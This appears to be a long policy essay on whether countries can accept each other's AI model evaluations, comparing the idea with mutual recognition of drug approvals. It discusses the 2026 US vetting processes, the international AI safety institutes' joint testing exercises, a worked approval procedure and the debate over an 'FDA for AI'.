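*Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), by Claude developer Anthropic, called for countries to develop shared standards and experiment with mutual recognition agreements. Under such agreements, two jurisdictions accept specified tests, inspections or certificates from each other. The paper mentioned medicine, food, cars and aircraft as industries with established safety testing, but did not discuss foreign drug approvals or explain which parts of an AI evaluation a country should accept.

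*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford, suggests that the EU AI Office and UK AISI recognise each other's evaluation results but keep tests that use sensitive information separate. Each would set its own limits on acceptable risk, so the proposal covers evaluation results but not the decisions based on them. Where methods are uncertain, the brief suggests that both institutes interpret the same evaluation independently, which is a useful safeguard against shared mistakes. When the brief was published, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so at first only UK AISI would have had results for the other to recognise.

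OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a federal system that would make testing compulsory without requiring a licence. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not block a release. Developers would publish the findings and their own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

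The same blueprint calls for annual outside audits under common standards, so that one jurisdiction could accept an audit done for another. These audits would check whether a company follows its safety framework and internal controls, not how capable a particular model is. Of the blueprint's proposals, they are the most like factory inspections and probably the easiest for another country to accept. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using advanced systems that lack a "recognized safety evaluation". It does not specify whose evaluations would count, so Congress would have to decide whether to recognize those done by foreign institutes.

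OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems, so that others can reuse one assessor's evidence. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluation report should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the resources available and the checks on the results. A report should also describe elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Without these details, a foreign institute could not tell whether a poor result was due to the model's limited ability or to a weak test.

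AI developers have an interest in mutual recognition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, predicted that they would not want to wait through many rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Drug companies have the same interest, and in both industries it can coincide with the public's.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which an international organisation would certify countries that have laws meeting minimum standards for AI and can enforce them. Member countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. The proposal draws mainly on aviation, shipping and finance. In aviation, for example, China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the requirements behind them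 meet international minimum standards.

Their plan would create a list of trusted regulators based on an assessment of how well they regulate, which the RESULT Act lacks. But Trager and colleagues assumed that countries would soon license AI developers or do something close to it. If a government only tests models, certifying it would show that its tests are sound, but not that it keeps dangerous models off the market.

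Chinese researchers have also joined the discussion. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from a project with Chinese and British leaders, recommends starting with shared methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring recognition of results. Its survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 40 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. If that is accurate, most countries would have few results of their own to offer, and mutual recognition would in practice mean relying on a handful of institutes.

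### The EU's legal route

The EU's AI Act already allows the EU to accept some foreign conformity assessments, which check whether a product or organisation meets a stated requirement. Under Article 39, an assessment body outside the EU can do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Under Recital 127, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 127*, the European Commission should pursue such agreements. The foreign body would check products against European rules rather than its own country's.

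When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, the Commission had yet to negotiate these agreements. Even a signed agreement would do little for the most advanced models, because Article 39 covers the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification. General-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have separate rules. Developers must evaluate the most powerful of these models under the AI Office's supervision, and no outside body issues a certificate that a foreign one could replace.

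The AI Office could still use a foreign evaluation as evidence. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that UK AISI's tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks could help developers show that they comply with the Act. Using the tests this way would be reliance, like the MHRA's use of foreign drug approvals.

### American vetting in 2026

Many of the leading developers are American, so other countries would gain most from an agreement that included the United States. US testing began on a voluntary basis. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

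On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a second process focused on hacking ability. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

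Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The measure banned foreigners from using Fable 5, the version open to the public, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, and that the department did not base it on a formal test or agreed threshold. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

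On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said that such a process should not become the long-term default. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. It argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a developer that has watched the government act against Anthropic cannot easily refuse a voluntary request.

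The drug comparison has appeared in this debate, though not as an argument for recognition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) imagines a country with a large drug industry and no FDA, where officials invite companies to show them safety data and insist that doing so is voluntary. Ten days later, the think tank complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get approval.

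The government completed its framework that summer but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the text. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

### Recognising a decision made in secret

A foreign government cannot judge a benchmark it isn't allowed to see. The United States could show the benchmark to a few close allies, but most countries would have to take it on trust. Some secrecy is justified because developers could train models to pass a published test, and detailed descriptions of hacking tasks could help attackers. But the agencies could keep the questions secret and still publish the abilities they test and the level of each that causes concern.

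Results are easier to share. CAISI could give a foreign institute a confidential report on its tests and findings even if the White House kept its criteria secret, and the institute could then apply its own threshold. Learning only that the National Security Agency had designated a model as "covered" would be much less useful if the institute didn't know the threshold for that designation.

Decisions are the hardest to recognise. A country that copied the American restrictions would have barred Anthropic's models on 12 June and readmitted them on 1 July, perhaps without knowing what had made them acceptable. It would also have adopted a measure aimed partly at its own citizens. The FDA's decision on whether a drug is safe for Americans is usually informative about patients elsewhere, but the American government is protecting its own security when it decides whether foreigners may use a model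 that is good at hacking. Publishing the criteria would not change that. Foreign governments therefore have more to gain from CAISI's findings than from White House approvals.

### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B have agreed to accept each other's evaluation results, and a developer in A wants to release a new model in both. The procedure below, including its deadlines, is invented, but each step is based on a feature of drug regulation.

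| Step | What happens | Drug-side feature |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer registers the exact version, with its safeguards, tools and standing instructions. | Medsafe checks that a medicine is the same product the foreign regulators approved. |
| Testing | A's institute tests the model for 30 days, using methods that B has already examined. | The FDA assessed European inspectorates before accepting their inspections. |
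| Transfer | B receives the full report, including details of elicitation. | The MHRA and Medsafe require complete foreign assessment reports. |
| Objection | B has 10 days to object and must give its reasons. | The RESULT Act sets a 30-day deadline and puts the burden of proof on the FDA. |
| Release | If B does not object, the developer can release the model there without a second test. B may still test it later. | The inspection agreement lets each side inspect any factory itself. |
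| Retesting | The developer submits major updates for a new evaluation. | Drug companies must seek approval for major changes to an approved product. |

The agreement has to settle what happens if B misses its deadline. Under the RESULT Act, a late decision would leave the drug unapproved, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead. Approval by default keeps the procedure quick, but an understaffed institute in B might then accept reports without reading them.

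B might also object to only part of the report. For example, it could accept A's findings on hacking but run its own tests for biological risks, just as a regulator could recognise a drug approval for one use only. This would save less time but would let each institute concentrate on what it does best.

The procedure takes 40 days. If B ran its own 30-day test after A finished, the two tests would take 60 days, so recognition would save 20. But if both institutes tested the model at the same time, they would finish in 30 days, and recognition would be slower. Recognition mainly saves work. If ten countries each ran a 30-day test, they would spend 300 institute-days on one model, while one full test and nine 10-day reviews would take 120. This matters because few countries have enough skilled evaluators.

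The drug approval model fits AI worst at release. A drug approved in A does not automatically reach pharmacies in B, but people in B may be able to use an online AI model as soon as it launches in A. The developer could block users in B until the objection period ends, though some would get around the block. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy, blocking will not work. B's objection would then matter only if it could also delay the release in A, and A is unlikely to give another country that power.

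Developers update models far more often than companies change drugs. If every update triggered the full procedure, every improvement would reach users 40 days late, including repairs to safeguards. Both OpenAI and the World Internet Conference would require a new review only for larger changes, but a small change can also matter, for instance if it gives the model a new tool. Anthropic's 2024 proposal for two-stage testing offers a way to identify which updates need a full review. The developer would run a quick automated test after each update, designed to err toward false alarms, and A's institute would repeat the thorough evaluation only when the quick test found a possible problem.

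## Whether one country's AI evaluation can stand in for another's

Drug approval works partly because regulators can assume that certain conditions hold. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) defines drug approval as compulsory testing backed by a veto and lists these conditions. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company behind it, and must know roughly what can go wrong and how often. Companies must also find it hard to develop or test a drug in secret. Carpenter doubts that AI meets these conditions. He was asking whether a government should license AI models at all, but a country that accepts another's evaluation depends on most of the same conditions, and also needs the two countries' tests to be comparable.

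### The same product everywhere

An approved pill has a fixed formula, but an AI model reaches the public through apps, search pages and other companies' software, each with its own instructions, tools and safeguards. Testers often use the application programming interface (API) instead of these products, which lets a program send requests straight to the model.

Testing through an API caused a dispute just before the 2026 US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters commonly ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), by the nonprofit's founder, Page Gardner, reported that 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten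 for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic told NPR some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of their work through the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a similar argument over an earlier test, when Meta and Google said that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on voting information.

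A foreign regulator could not be sure that Claude's score described the product its own citizens use. Evaluators could partly address this by recording exactly which version they tested. Results showing what a model can do with its safeguards removed describe the model itself, so they should hold in any country where people have the same model and no better tools. Results from safeguard tests hold only for products that have those safeguards, and perhaps only in the language of the test. In Gardner's study, the chatbots refused or failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Countries should therefore be more willing to accept foreign findings about dangerous abilities than about safeguards.

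Carpenter raises the harder problem that other people can cheaply adapt some models, and an adapted model may behave differently from the one an institute tested. Regulators will have too many adaptations to examine properly if they treat each as a new product, but they may miss a dangerous one if they examine only a few. Drug regulators rarely face this problem, because pharmacists and patients do not reformulate pills. For models with published weights, an institute could retrain a copy itself and report how dangerous it became, which would cover many later adaptations but not all.

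### Comparable tests

The international network of AI institutes has published three joint exercises that show how far its members' tests agree. The network did not name the models used in the third exercise.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual benchmark | Fourteen, on the multilingual benchmark |
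| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Resistance to harmful requests; hacking (Mistral Large only) | Ten |
| July 2025 | Two models on fraud and data leaks, two on hacking | About 1,500 fraud and leakage tasks; two hacking benchmarks | Nine, for fraud and leaks |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same mathematics benchmark, with eight worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, against 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. The three teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

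Their reading scores differed because the American team put more effort into elicitation. It spent longer refining its prompts and told the model to reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7, compared with 73.3 in the British test. Neither team made a mistake, but a country that accepted the British figure would have thought the model weaker than it was.

In February 2025 Singapore ran safeguard tests on two models in ten languages and used other language models to grade the answers. The grades looked fairly similar across languages until native speakers checked them and found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against using the results to judge whether either model was fit for release.

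The July 2025 exercise tested agents, models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as posting messages from a file in which one message contains a password. The two models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and in most languages they were too lenient. In the hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. A setting that makes a model's answers more random reduced one agent's accuracy but hardly affected the other's, so giving every model identical settings may favour some over others.

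Korea and Singapore later came closer to a trial of recognition. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how each country's institute built its own test system and ran the same 12 office and customer-service scenarios on the same three models, with the same model as grader. On Singapore's six scenarios, both institutes found that one model, labelled Model B, was by far the safest with private data. It met every safety criterion in 100 percent of Singapore's runs and 98.3 percent of Korea's. But it fully completed the task in 58.3 percent of Singapore's runs, the best of the three models, and in 35 percent of Korea's, the worst.

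With 60 runs in each country, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The scoring rule exaggerates the gap, though, because a run counted as complete only if the agent met every requirement. Model B met 91 percent of the individual requirements in Singapore and 86 percent in Korea. Either country could have relied on the other's results to identify the safest agent, but not the one most likely to finish the job. If the threshold had been a 50 percent completion rate, Model B would have passed in one country and failed in the other.

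UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that the network's members had agreed on by February 2026. Most concern how to plan and report an evaluation. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance and decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should also check transcripts for faults and report each result with its uncertainty and the elicitation methods used. The members had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be or how to test a whole system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone. The principles would help one institute interpret another's score, but two institutes that followed them could still get different scores.

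The exercises also provide little evidence about whether all ten members could check one another's work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran and scored them. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

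### Who bears the harm

A drug's risks fall mostly on the people who take it, but someone can use an AI model to attack people who have never used it. Sumner's consent form would not address that risk, because a user cannot accept it on behalf of everyone else.

This changes the inequality for a second review, which is worth its delay only if p × L exceeds D × B. Suppose a new model would bring a country $6 billion a year more in benefits than existing models do, and a second test takes a month. The delay then costs $500 million. If the worst outcome is $2 billion of harm to users, the second test is worth the delay only if its chance of preventing that harm is above 25 percent. If the worst outcome is an attack on the country's infrastructure that does $200 billion of damage, the chance only has to be above 0.25 percent.

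For AI, p is the product of three guesses. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, a 20 percent chance that the first institute would miss the danger, and a 50 percent chance that the second would then find it and stop the release. Multiplying these gives p = 1 percent, so the second test prevents $2 billion of harm on average, which easily justifies the delay. But if the second institute uses much the same tasks and prompts as the first, it might catch only one in twenty of the first institute's misses. Then p falls to 0.1 percent, the second test prevents only $200 million of harm on average, and the country would do better to accept the first result.

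L should include only the harm that the second country can prevent. Once developers have released a model abroad, attackers there can use it against any country, including one that has refused to allow it. A second test therefore does the most good before the model's first release anywhere, and much less if countries test it only after it has been released elsewhere.

Delay can harm third parties too. The 2026 essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that AI can read scans, speed up drug research and find security holes. A hospital that uses a new model to repair its software protects patients who know nothing about the model. According to the essay, models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a one-month wait uses up 7 to 10 percent of a model's useful life. Giving security teams early access, as the essay suggests, would reduce the harm from delay because they could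 begin repairs while the second institute was still testing.

### What evaluators can tell each other

Drug regulators can exchange trial reports without making any drug more dangerous, but AI institutes that share hacking tasks, or the tricks that got past a model's safeguards, risk having them reach attackers or developers who could train models on them.

The Canadian institute has proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as biological or hacking datasets, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This compromise is sensible for publication but less satisfactory between institutes, because in 2024 the teams found the cause of Singapore's low mathematics score only by reading one another's code and logs. For the most dangerous abilities, the details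 a foreign institute would need to check a result are often the ones the original evaluator most wants to protect.

Trade secrets also complicate mutual recognition. A developer may, in confidence, show an institute an unreleased model or explain how its safeguards work. Drug companies have similar worries about confidentiality, and under the FDA's file-sharing programme the company decides whether its file goes abroad. AI developers could be given the same choice, but an agreement would need to stop them from sharing only the favourable reports. American rules may also prevent sharing. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the White House's unpublished framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

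Close allies could get around some of this by sending people instead of files. British testers could sit in on an American evaluation, read the logs there and bring a few tasks of their own, much as American officials observed European audits before the FDA accepted European factory inspections. Countries that trust each other less would have to rely on summaries, and would have good reason to keep testing for themselves.

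### Shared mistakes and the easiest evaluator

If every country relies on one institute, they will all repeat its mistakes. If Britain and the United States had accepted Singapore's first mathematics score, all three would have underrated Llama by about six points. That would not have hurt anyone, but a similar mistake about how well a model can help build a biological weapon might.

Making tests comparable can increase the risk that institutes share the same errors. For the hacking tests in February 2025, the institutes agreed on their prompts in advance and used the same British software, Inspect, which saved them a lot of time. Korea and Singapore also used the same model to grade their agents. If that grader was too lenient, both countries' results were skewed in the same way, and the human reviewers who might have noticed read only a tenth of the transcripts. As with drugs, a second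 approval adds little protection when both reviewers rely on the same faulty evidence. Institutes need common rules for reporting, but there is a case for keeping some of their tasks and graders separate.

Recognition also gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient institute. Carpenter expects AI laboratories to move towards places where regulation costs less, and argues that common requirements matter more for AI than for medicines because the risks can spread. A developer that can use one country's evaluation everywhere can benefit from lenient testing without moving. The best defence is probably to let the receiving country decide whose tests it will accept, and to make developers disclose every official evaluation of the model, including those with bad results. Similarly, New Zealand's medicines regulator will not use its fast route for a drug that any recognised regulator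 has rejected.

This does not mean that every country should repeat every test. An institute with little computing power and few specialists may fail to bring out a dangerous ability, and its falsely reassuring result could do more harm than no result. In guidance also summarised by UK AISI, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. In most countries, another general hacking test would not change any decision.

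Tests in a country's own languages, or of frauds common there, are more likely to find problems that foreign evaluations miss. Adan and colleagues report that automated grading of AI agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where the institutes running the tests would have struggled to notice the errors. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Two or three well-equipped institutes could then test separately for the most dangerous abilities while the others covered what those institutes are likely to miss. This would use scarce evaluators better than having ten institutes run the same test, and would be safer than relying on one institute.

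### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Accepting a foreign licence matters only if governments license AI, and Americans have argued about whether they should since at least 2023, when the researcher Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed something like the FDA. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The White House soon played this down, and in July its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the administration and the industry might settle on a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. In October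 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed FDA-style approval (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies to Hassett, and much of it applies Tabarrok's case to software, including the "invisible graveyard". It adds that start-ups and universities, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers and delays, and that making developers seek permission for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. But it misleadingly compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which a model stays current. Most of those years go on research and trials, and the FDA's own review takes about one. The American vetting process introduced in June allows the government up to 30 days.

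Carpenter leaves aside whether the FDA is too slow. He worries most about harms that nobody has thought of. Doctors and drug reviewers have had a century to learn where to look, and they know that many drugs damage the liver. AI evaluators have no comparable list of known harms, so they have to imagine what might go wrong before they can estimate how likely it is. A model could therefore pass every test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested, which is a reason to be cautious about licensing and to want several institutes with different ideas about what to look for. Carpenter does not call drug-style approval impossible. He thinks it would be easier if a few large companies dominated the industry, and that governments could try parts of it and reverse them if they failed.

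People who oppose licensing can still want recognition in countries that have it. The essay's first example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it. Recognition would have removed that wait while leaving the FDA in place, a compromise that Klein and Tabarrok accepted. If several governments required approval for AI models, one accepted review would be much cheaper for a start-up than five. The essay already supports voluntary testing, common standards and information sharing, which are most of what countries need to accept one another's results. The essay's supporters would have more reason to resist the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, because it would spread the licensing they want to prevent.
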